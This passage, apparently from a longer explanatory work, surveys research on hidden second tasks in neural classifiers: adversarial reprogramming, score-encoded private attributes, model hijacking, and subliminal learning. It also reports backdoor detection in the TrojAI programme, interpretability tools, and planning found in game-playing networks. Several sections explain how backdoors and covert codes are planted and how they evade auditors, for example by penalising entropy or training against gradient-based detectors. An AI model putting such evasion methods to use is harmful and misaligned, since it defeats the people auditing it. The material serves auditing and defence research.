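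Song and Shmatikov also tried to remove the extra information by training the gender classifier against a second model that predicted race from the inner layer. This lowered the accuracy of predicting race from 62% to 53% and hardly affected the gender labels. They then trained a converter to turn the censored layer's values into those of a separate network that recognised race, and accuracy rose again to 59%. This kind of censoring also requires a list of attributes to remove, with examples of each, so it can't remove an attribute that nobody has thought of.

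Little of this information reaches the outputs of an ordinary two-label classifier. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, trained a smile detector on photographs of celebrities and then trained a decoder to predict gender from the detector's scores. The decoder was right 68% of the time, but two thirds of the people in the training photographs were women, so always predicting "woman" would have been right almost as often.

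### Repurposing a classifier through its input

A user can also give a classifier a new task without changing any of its weights. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed this with six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

Their first new task was counting. Each input was a picture 36 pixels wide that showed between one and ten white squares. They placed it in the middle of an image up to 299 pixels wide and filled the rest with a coloured pattern. They also gave the first ten ImageNet labels new meanings, so that "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Then they adjusted the pattern *P* to minimise the average of

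−log *p*(*h*(*y*) | *x* + *P*),

where *x* is the small picture on a blank background, *y* is the correct count, *h*(*y*) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and *p* is the probability the network gives to that label. (They added a small penalty to keep the pattern from fitting the training pictures too closely.) This is how training normally adjusts weights, except that here the weights stayed fixed and the pattern changed. The finished pattern works for every picture, so the user needs to compute it only once.

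They repeated this for handwritten digits, for digits with shuffled pixels, and for the photographs in CIFAR-10. The table gives each network's accuracy on new images. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Counting squares | Digits | Shuffled digits | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
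| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

Shuffling the pixels removes any resemblance to a photograph, yet the networks did about as well as before. So reprogramming doesn't depend on the new images resembling the old ones.

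The method can't work on a classifier with a single layer of weighted sums. In such a classifier, the pattern adds a constant to each label's score that is the same for every picture. This can favour one label but can't change how the digit's pixels affect the scores. A pattern can change this in a network with ReLU layers. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(*x* + *p*), where *x* comes from the digit and lies between 0 and 1, and *p* comes from the pattern. The unit returns *x* if *p* is 0, but returns 0 for every digit if *p* is −1. A pattern can therefore switch units on and off to select which of the network's computations affect the result.

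Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed an Inception V3 network whose training had included deliberately altered images, a standard defence against small changes to an image, and it still reached 97.5% accuracy on digits. A proof of local robustness wouldn't exclude this kind of reprogramming either, because the coloured pattern is a large change. The team also hid a digit and its pattern as a faint disturbance in an ordinary photograph, although accuracy was lower.

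The user needs the weights to adjust the pattern in this way, but more recent methods require less access. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that needs only black-box access. It evolves short programs that transform the input, and it exploits biases already present in the classifier's decisions. Reprogramming also has legitimate uses. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) treats it as a way to reuse a fixed network, for example to turn an ImageNet classifier into one for medical images.

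### Does the network need any training?

Elsayed and colleagues concluded from the last column of the table that a network's original training matters, though they suspected the untrained networks might do badly for a simpler reason, such as poorly scaled weights. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) found that scaling was important. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 images of random noise through each untrained network, and left the weights random.

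They also blended the digit with the pattern instead of putting it in the middle, so the digit made up about 5% of the mixture. Five of their six untrained networks classified 89% to 92% of the digits correctly, and the sixth classified 72%. Inception V3 scored 90%, twice its score in the earlier experiment. For an easy task like this, much of the flexibility comes from the network's design rather than its training.

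They proved a matching result for random networks with one hidden layer. If the layer has no more units than the input has numbers, and the input is large enough, some pattern gives the network close to perfect accuracy on certain simple two-label tasks. The pattern suppresses only the units that don't help with the new task.

A second theorem in the same paper gives some hope to people who want narrow components. If a network is trained indefinitely on two very cleanly separated classes of examples, every inner unit either fades away or settles on one of two directions, one for each class. This leaves a pattern almost nothing to select from, and for a large family of new tasks no pattern does much better than guessing. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and idealised data, and Englert and Lazić left open whether long training has this effect in practice.

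### How much of the work do the mappings do?

When a classifier is made to recognize digits, the network itself has to tell a 3 from an 8, because the pattern and the table that translates labels, both supplied by the user, are the same for every digit. This is true even though the pattern is large, with about 266,000 adjustable numbers for Inception V3.

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, measured the contributions with a much smaller set of mappings. They reused classifiers trained on upright digits to classify sideways digits as odd or even. The user could rotate the image by one of four angles and assign "odd" or "even" to each of the ten original labels. That allows 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 combinations, so the user contributes 12 bits in total.

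Choosing new label meanings without rotating the image left two different networks with errors on 40% and 35% of digits. Adding the rotation cut the errors to 1.0% and 0.6%, and 50 labelled examples were enough to find the right combination. When the table could only apply a threshold to the original label, the rotation alone left about a third of the answers wrong. With untrained weights, the error rates were 44% and 51% even with both mappings. Twelve bits are too few to make up for a lack of training, which Englert and Lazić's patterns apparently do with at least 150,000 numbers each.

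Ye and colleagues also proved that the error remaining after unlimited training, beyond what the task makes unavoidable, has exactly two parts. One arises when the classifier gives the same label to inputs that need different answers, because no table can separate them. The other comes from limits on which tables the user may choose. The bracket classifier has two labels, so each query can return at most one bit about a new task. To identify one of eight workers from their gloves, a user would need at least three queries, each with a different pattern.

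The output mapping can do much more when there are more labels. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) compares several mappings on the same frozen ImageNet network. Its new method, which doesn't repeatedly adjust a pattern in the image, reached 89% accuracy in recognising 102 kinds of flower, compared with 23% for an older method called ILM. But the older method did slightly better on traffic signs, 77% against 76%, so a better output mapping doesn't always make up for an unadjusted input.

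### Two answers in one score

Whoever trains the classifier has more power than a user, because the second task can work on ordinary inputs. The code in the bracket classifier's scores that reveals a worker's glove is an example of what Malekzadeh and colleagues built. The simplest version combines two classifiers, one for the official task and one for a private attribute. Each returns 0 or 1, and the component reports

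score = 0.8 × official answer + 0.2 × private answer.

Suppose the official answer is 1 for a faulty bracket and the private answer is 1 for a red glove. There are four possible scores:

- 0 for a sound bracket and no red glove
- 0.2 for a sound bracket and a red glove
- 0.8 for a faulty bracket and no red glove
- 1 for a faulty bracket and a red glove

The factory compares the score with 0.5 and always gets the right label. Somebody who knows the code can tell from the same score both whether the bracket is faulty and whether there is a red glove. If the two answers had equal weight in the score, the code would fail, because 0.5 could mean either a sound bracket with a red glove or a faulty bracket without one.

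A classifier that returned only four different scores would soon arouse suspicion, and anyone who could inspect its architecture would see that it contained two classifiers. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also trained single networks of an ordinary design to do both tasks. In one version, training makes the network more confident about people without the private attribute than about people with it. The probabilities (0.95, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.25) give the same label, but their entropies, which measure uncertainty, are 0.29 and 0.81 bits. Someone reading the outputs can then infer the attribute by checking whether the entropy exceeds a threshold.

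In another version, the researchers trained the classifier together with a small decoder network, so that the two learned their own encoding. The table shows how accurately a decoder could read four attributes from the raw scores of a smile detector. An ordinary smile detector was right about smiles 92.2% of the time.

| Private attribute | Read from an ordinary detector | Read from a coded detector | Classifier trained on the attribute alone | Smile accuracy of the coded detector |
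|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 79.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Gender | 68.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 92.2% |

The 79.6% result for open mouths mostly reflects people's tendency to open their mouths when they smile. Apart from that result, an ordinary detector revealed little, while a coded one revealed nearly as much as a separate classifier would. Performance on the official task fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

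The code could carry more information in raw scores than in the probabilities that softmax produces from them. With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so they amount to a single number. The entropy method still revealed gender from that number 94% of the time, while the classifier detected smiles with 91.7% accuracy. A code can also carry an attribute with more values than the classifier has labels. From the raw scores of a classifier with two age groups, a decoder identified which of five racial groups a person belonged to 73% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary classifier. The age labels were as accurate as before.

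### Could an auditor notice the code?

An auditor cannot identify the coded detectors by their accuracy, since some were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Malekzadeh and colleagues expected uncertainty to be a better clue, because the scores must vary somewhat to carry a message. In a classifier with three age groups, the average entropy was 0.48 bits for an ordinary network and 0.63 for one that encoded race.

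But the trainer can suppress this clue by penalising entropy during training. One coded classifier then averaged 0.36 bits of entropy, less than the ordinary network, and race could still be read from its raw scores with 82% accuracy, down from 83%. When the interface released only probabilities, reducing entropy to a similar level caused a larger drop in accuracy, from 73% to 65%.

The researchers also tried to destroy the code by setting the smallest weights to zero, reasoning that the code used capacity the official task didn't need. Removing up to half of the weights left much of the code readable, especially in networks trained with the entropy penalty.

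An auditor who suspects that the scores encode a particular attribute has a much better test. The auditor can train a decoder on the scores, as the attacker would, using photographs labelled for that attribute, and check whether they reveal more than an ordinary classifier's scores do. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators might do something like this. A code that a decoder can read 97% of the time would be obvious. But the auditor has to think of the attribute first and find suitable photographs, and the supplier may be the only one who has them. The factory could avoid most of this work by discarding the scores.

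### Hijacked data and rearranged weights

A second task can also get into a classifier through its training data, even if the trainer is honest. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, disguised images from a new task as ordinary training images and added them to the training set. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for celebrity faces then recognised disguised digits more than 99% of the time and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their original tasks. Accuracy on harder second tasks was lower, at 59% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 74% for the face classifier.

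The attacker in those experiments couldn't choose a hidden task with more labels than the original task. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by giving the attacker control of training and a private extra layer that translates the classifier's scores. The method worked even with four times as many hidden labels as original ones. On most datasets, the hidden task reached more than 85% of a clean network's accuracy, and the original task kept about 98%. *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) hides the second task in a small synthetic dataset that stands in for a much larger one, so the attacker needs few samples.

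Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hid entire networks in another network's weights. A secret key specifies how to reorder the weights, and the reordered network does a different task. They fitted four image tasks into one network of standard size, and its accuracy on each task was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on that task alone.

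They also proved that deciding whether any reordering of a network's weights does well on a given task is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the networks they trained are hard to check. Such a reordering may also exist for an innocent network. In their experiments, weights trained only on the public task could often be reordered to do well on another one.

This result matters less for the factory than the score code does. The hidden network does nothing until somebody with the file and the key reorders the weights, so it can't affect a bracket's label. Someone could use the method to smuggle a model into or out of a company.

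### Learning digits from noise

If the factory distrusts the supplier's classifier, it might train a fresh network to imitate the classifier's outputs and then discard the original, hoping to leave any hidden functions behind. This is called distillation. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested it on their coded smile detectors, using new unlabeled photographs and a copy with layers half the size of the original's. In one test, the accuracy of reading gender from the scores fell only from 92.7% to 91.6%, because the copy had learned to reproduce the scores, including the code in them.

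A stranger result is that a copy can learn a task from outputs that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. They used a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The steps were as follows:

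1. They made two networks with identical random weights, a teacher and a student.
2. They trained the teacher on 50,000 handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. They showed the teacher and the student images of random noise and trained the student to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs.
4. They tested the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student classified digits correctly 55% of the time on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training data contained no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, and training never adjusted the weights that lead directly to the student's own digit outputs.

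This happened because all 13 outputs share layers. When the teacher learned digits, those layers changed, which also changed the meaningless outputs. To match those outputs, the student had to change its own shared layers, and because it started from the same weights, it tended to change them in a similar way. Kitkana and Arora measured this by comparing the direction of each training step with the direction that would have most improved the student at digits. The two directions were slightly similar on 78% of steps. The average similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but the effect added up over training.

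They then removed the agreeing part from each step. The student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10%. This is good evidence that the agreement causes the transfer. A milder remedy, which keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%. Removing the agreeing part isn't much use to an auditor, because calculating that part requires examples of the task the student isn't supposed to learn.

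Other groups have examined the same experiment. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students that could adjust only the added constants, not the weights, scored close to chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses mathematically how a training step on a noise image changes the student's answer about a digit.

The theory behind subliminal learning applies to students whose starting weights are close to the teacher's, so the factory could reduce this risk by choosing its own at random instead of accepting the supplier's. That wouldn't remove a code from the scores that the student learns to copy, or a backdoor whose trigger appears in the images used for copying.

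### Could the second task be a goal?

Second tasks are common and often easy to add, but none of these experiments produced a classifier with a goal. The networks learned from fixed answers or from another network's outputs, never from the effects of their own outputs. People also supplied whatever made the second ability useful, such as a pattern around the input, a decoder for the scores or a key to the weights.

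A malicious trainer could choose a more worrying second task. The methods of Guo and colleagues or He and colleagues might hide something like the Atari player in a harmless-looking network, though none of the experiments described here did this. To train a hidden player that pursued a goal in the bracket factory, the trainer would need a simulation of the factory or access to the real one.

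## Tests of detectors and inspection of the internals

Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted in image classifiers come from ordinary training on doctored photographs and use no cryptography. The proofs of undetectability therefore don't apply to them, and only experiments can show how often an auditor would find one.

### What a clean test shows

The simplest experiment is to run the classifier on a large random sample of task inputs and count the faults. If the classifier goes wrong on a share *p* of these inputs, the chance that a sample of *n* reveals nothing is

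(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no faults in a million photographs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is at most about three in a million. At 10,000 brackets a day, the bracket factory could still get about one wrong label a month. Collecting the sample would take 100 days, and someone would have to check all million brackets by other means.

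The bound holds only for photographs that arise in the same way as the sample. Many classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each made up of 150,528 values, so there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images. Nearly all of them look like static and will never reach the classifier. But the possible images also include every photograph that would activate the blue-paint backdoor, and the figure of three in a million doesn't cover those photographs if nobody uses the paint while the auditor is collecting the sample.

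The auditor could imitate an attacker by pasting patches onto the photographs. Trying random patches is hopeless if the trigger has to match exactly, since even a three-by-three-pixel patch has about 10⁶⁵ possible forms. However, most planted triggers still work after slight changes, which a detector can use to find them.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, tested such detectors in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a long series of contests between research teams. The organisers, including NIST, trained 19,264 models for these contests and planted backdoors in about half. Nearly 6,500 of the models were image classifiers for the detection rounds.

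In the early image rounds, the classifiers had to recognise traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The trigger could be a coloured polygon or a filter that tinted the whole picture. Some triggers worked on only one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. To make a classifier this selective, the organisers also put the polygon on other signs during training and kept those labels correct.

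The organisers published some of each round's models and identified which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the rest on their own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, which ran on those servers without an internet connection and returned a probability that each withheld model had a backdoor. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours, so the organisers held back another set of models to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the test by trial and error. This test is more demanding than those in a typical research paper, where the same people plant the backdoors and design the detector.

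The contests were easier than a real audit in one respect. The teams usually had many clean and backdoored models from the same source to learn from, while the factory has one file and no clean version to compare it with. Some later rounds were closer to the factory's situation, with only one clean and one backdoored model published.

### Reading the weights or rebuilding the trigger

The teams relied mainly on two methods. One was weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the classifier. For example, if a trigger makes the classifier label every image a stop sign, the last layer has to map a huge variety of images to that label, and in many network designs its weights for the label add up to an unusually large total. More general detectors feed many such statistics to a second classifier, trained on models known to be backdoored or clean. This is fast,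 but the auditor gets only a probability and no trigger to show the supplier.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a common version, the detector picks a target label and searches for a patch that changes other images to that label. It replaces each image *x* with

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mt*,

where *t* is the pattern on the patch and *m* is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The detector adjusts *m* and *t* to raise the target label's probability while keeping the patch small. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed classifiers in much the same way, but without having to keep the pattern small. If a tiny patch is enough to change nearly every image to one label, the model probably has a backdoor. A detector may have to repeat the search for every label, which is slow for a classifier with 1,000 labels but not for the bracket classifier, which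 has only two.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models. The table shows how well three teams' trigger-inversion detectors did in the image rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Round | Models in the test set | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
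|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

A score of 0.93 corresponds roughly to a detector that catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones. About half the models in the contests had backdoors, but suppose that only one supplied classifier in 100 does. Out of 10,000 classifiers, the detector would flag 85 with backdoors and 1,485 without, so only about one in 18 flagged classifiers would have a backdoor. Of the 8,430 that passed, 15 would have backdoors. Passing the test would therefore lower the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%, which is useful but falls well short of verification.

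### Detectors outside their own round

These scores also come from detectors that the teams had developed for that particular round. To see how specialised they were, the organisers took the detectors from three successive image rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February detectors did well on both the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones, so some teams were learning to generalise. But all three rounds used image classifiers with similar triggers, and a malicious supplier could choose a different task or kind of trigger.

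A supplier could also design the backdoor to defeat the search. Gradient-based inversion works partly because patterns close to the trigger also activate the backdoor, which makes it easier to find. Some of the TrojAI researchers developed a training method called GRASP that reduces how many of these nearby patterns work, and gradient-based detectors then missed the backdoor.

Weight analysis also failed on some sets of models. One team's simple version scored 0.99 on the image classifiers of September 2022, but only 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on a later set of models that locate objects in pictures. The best detector from any team scored 0.93 on that later set. One difficulty is that reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. On a separate set of small digit classifiers, each trained from its own random starting weights,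 the same method scored 0.54. Sorting the weights by size first, which makes their original order irrelevant, raised the score to 0.87.

TrojAI's closest test for agent-like behaviour used small networks that steer a figure across a grid. A clean network avoids squares of lava and heads for a green goal. The organisers rewarded the backdoored networks for entering the lava whenever a trigger altered their input. SRI's detector measured how each network's choices and estimates of future reward respond to small changes in the input. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the clean network reacts against the lava and the backdoored one does not, even without a trigger. The detector scored 0.99, and 0.98 on a new set of grids without any adjustment. This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny and everyone knew what a clean network should avoid. The bracket classifier also has no estimate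 of future reward to examine.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In most of the programme rounds examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. One possible reason is that ordinary training also produces weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". For example, a classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and anyone who notices can exploit this.

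The organisers attacked the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022 with patches of their own to find out how closely accidental triggers resemble planted backdoors. They used the same kind of search as trigger inversion, and their smallest patches covered between 5% and 15% of the sign's area, like the planted triggers. In backdoored classifiers, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored classifiers. But none of the smallest accidental triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted ones nearly always worked. A plain black patch sometimes worked too, though much less often than an optimised one.

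A strong, reliable trigger suggests that somebody planted it, while a weaker one could be an accident or a poor attack. The difference matters if the factory wants to sue the supplier, but it matters less for judging whether the classifier does only its task, because a patch that gets scrap past inspection half the time is a serious fault whoever caused it.

### Removing a suspected backdoor

A factory that finds a backdoor might prefer to repair the classifier instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying two fractions:

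(*A* − *A*′)/*A* × *C*′/*C*.

*A* and *A*′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and *C* and *C*′ are the corresponding accuracies on ordinary images. A repair that cut the success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. A broken classifier that ignored its input would not score well, even though its trigger would no longer work.

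Deleting some of the weights scored 0.52 on image classifiers, and the triggers still worked 24% of the time. SRI did much better with a second network that corrects the classifier's internal values as it runs. With this network, triggers worked 7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 96% in the backdoored classifiers and 98% in the clean ones. SRI had trained the network on 288 similar classifiers, half of which had known backdoors. Even with such results, Reese and colleagues warn that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A factory can measure the remaining success rate only for triggers it knows about. Repairing a clean classifier can also make it less accurate for no benefit.

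### Room to hide

The programme also found that excess capacity makes backdoors harder to find. If a network needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task, a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A large network with an easy task has many weights that hardly matter, so a backdoor can consist of small changes spread over all of them. One team kept the images and the trigger type the same and found that weight analysis became less accurate as the networks grew.

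The team warned against relying too heavily on this trend, because the larger networks also differed in design and gave the detector more statistics to sort through with the same number of examples. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to the bracket factory. If the two-label classifier began as a large general network, it is oversized for its easy task, and weight analysis is likely to work worst in that situation. A smaller network would be easier to inspect, provided it was accurate enough.

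### Recognising a trigger

Trigger inversion produces an image that a person still has to interpret. Casper and colleagues tested how well people can do this with a benchmark described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), and later opened it to other researchers in a contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The contest used a single ImageNet classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Four responded to a small picture, such as a smiley face, four to a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and eight to an everyday object that happened to be in the photograph, such as a fork.

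The organisers revealed 12 of the triggers in advance. For each one, entrants had to produce ten images or captions from the classifier. The organisers then showed these to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method in the original benchmark, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time on average, and one contest entry set a new record.

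Reese and colleagues give the full results for another entry, FEUD, which had the second-highest average. FEUD searches for a patch, then uses one AI model to describe it in words and another to redraw it more realistically. People recognised the clownfish trigger from FEUD's images 92% of the time, the sandwich 88% and the fork 85%. They recognised the strawberry 17% of the time, elephant skin and wood grain 5% each, and the apple 3%. The average over all 12 triggers was about 45%.

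Some of the failures would have misled an auditor. The jaguar-style trigger made the classifier label any image as a vizsla, a breed of dog. FEUD described the trigger as a dog standing in the grass with a toy, so it had apparently recovered the appearance of a vizsla instead. The other entries also did badly on styles. Casper and colleagues conclude that current tools can uncover small pictures and everyday objects, but that styles "remain elusive".

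For the four secret triggers, contestants had to name the object without a list of options. Two of the five entries got all four right: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these, TextCAVs, tested the classifier's sensitivity to a long list of words and compared the results with those from a clean ImageNet classifier. Identifying all four is impressive because the triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time. But the contestants knew that the backdoors existed and which wrong label each one produced. The bracket factory would have to search without knowing whether a backdoor existed, and it may not have a clean classifier for comparison.

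### Listing every feature

Trigger inversion can only find the kinds of trigger it searches for. A more ambitious idea, called enumerative safety, is to list everything a network can represent and show that nothing on the list is dangerous. In the Anthropic paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) saw this as a promising way to rule out behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The list would consist of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a colour or a curve. If the bracket classifier's list included workers' gloves, the auditor would know what to investigate, and if the list was complete and did not include gloves, the auditor could stop worrying about them.

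Many neurons, the units that make up each layer, respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to explain why. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent five features, each of which is rarely present. It can assign the features to five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and −0.81 along the other two. The next layer can ignore every reading below 0.5 and still identify the right feature, as long as two features seldom occur together. Packing features in this way is called superposition, and it makes a list of neurons nearly useless as a list of features.

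A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites a layer's values *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction that stands for one possible feature, and each *f* is the amount of that feature in the current input. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. People then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it.

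In 2023 researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features, many of them recognisable. The method also works on image classifiers. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and found curve detectors that earlier studies of single neurons had missed.

None of these lists is complete. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet but found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although the model could name them all. The lists also omit anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which may include a hidden function.

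Even a complete list of features might not reveal the blue-paint backdoor. The classifier could represent "blue" and "top left corner" for innocent reasons, and the backdoor could be a connection that adds to the "sound" score when both are present. The auditor would also have to examine how features combine, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make these connections easier to follow by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit is connected to only a few others. They could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models take much more computing to reach a given level of ability, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model. The extra computing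 might be acceptable for a bracket classifier, which needs little ability. However, the experiments were on language models and did not include a search for planted backdoors.

In work published in January 2026, the TrojAI organisers tested whether sparse autoencoders could reveal a planted backdoor. They compared two language models that answer questions about a text, one clean and one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, and many of the features matched recognisable concepts, such as quantities, music or the recent past.

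The organisers then looked for a feature that signalled the backdoor. They compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, in three sets of texts. One set contained the trigger "playfully", another contained the harmless word "talkative", and the third was a random sample. If the autoencoders had captured the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. In several layers the backdoored model showed a larger change, but the same happened in comparisons without the trigger. The test was inconclusive, even though the organisers knew which model had the backdoor and what the trigger was.

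### Probes and interventions

Looking for one specific property in a network is easier than listing everything in it. A probe is a small model used to detect a chosen property from a network's internal values. The simplest kind takes the average of these values over inputs with the property and subtracts the average over inputs without it. The result is a direction, and the further a new input's values lie along it, the more likely the property is to be present.

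The TrojAI organisers trained such probes on backdoored language models to detect when a backdoor was active. The best layer's probe scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, and above 0.99 on half of the backdoors. In most models, the probes were already about as accurate as they would get after the fourth of 32 layers. The probes succeeded where the autoencoders had not, but the organisers had trained them on examples containing the trigger, which a factory would have only if it had already found the backdoor.

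A probe can also be misleading, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier held information about people's identities that it had no apparent use for. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the internal values that represent it and watch the output. To test whether the bracket classifier's score depends on the worker's glove, an auditor could run the classifier on two photographs that differ only in the glove, copy the values that represent the glove from one run into the other, and check whether the score changes.

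### Planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers have also combined probes and interventions to look for planning, which is closer to agent-like behaviour than a backdoor is. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Like AlphaGo's policy network, it has the form of a classifier with moves as labels. The full program also searches through future positions, but the network has no search procedure built in.

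"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles with one best sequence of moves that is hard to find without thinking ahead. In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the network's internal values for one square of the board with values from a slightly different position. For most squares, this had little effect on the network's choice of move. The effect was much larger for squares that pieces would reach later in the winning sequence, although the network only had to choose the first move. Disabling the parts of the network that carry information from those squares to the first move also made it worse at finding that move. A probe could predict the player's second move in the sequence from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

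Jenner and colleagues did not work out the network's exact algorithm or test whether it compares different sequences of moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences and processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

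Planning inside a network doesn't always determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that a network solves partway through its layers and then gets wrong. In these cases the look-ahead can work normally, but general tendencies learned in training override it in later layers. An auditor who judged the network only by its moves might conclude that it doesn't plan.

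The chess result also weakens the argument that classifiers are safe because training on fixed answers keeps them from learning to plan. Leela's network learned by imitating the moves that the complete program chose after searching ahead. The correct answer in each training step was fixed, as it is for the bracket classifier, but the network still learned to look ahead because this helped it predict the answers. Training on fixed answers can therefore produce planning if the answers themselves come from planning. Whether a bracket is cracked doesn't depend on future events, so looking ahead would help the bracket classifier much less, unless its labels reflect the plans of the inspectors who supplied them.

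In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned from rewards, and its designers gave it no planning procedure. Unlike the bracket classifier, it has a memory and can do several rounds of internal computation before each move.

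The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, where the player would go and which way it would later push a box. They could see a plan form in these readings before the player carried it out. When they altered the plan inside the network, the player's behaviour changed, so the plan was guiding the moves. During training, plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to play better with extra time to compute. The network's learned procedure resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at once.

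### Looking for a plan in an image classifier

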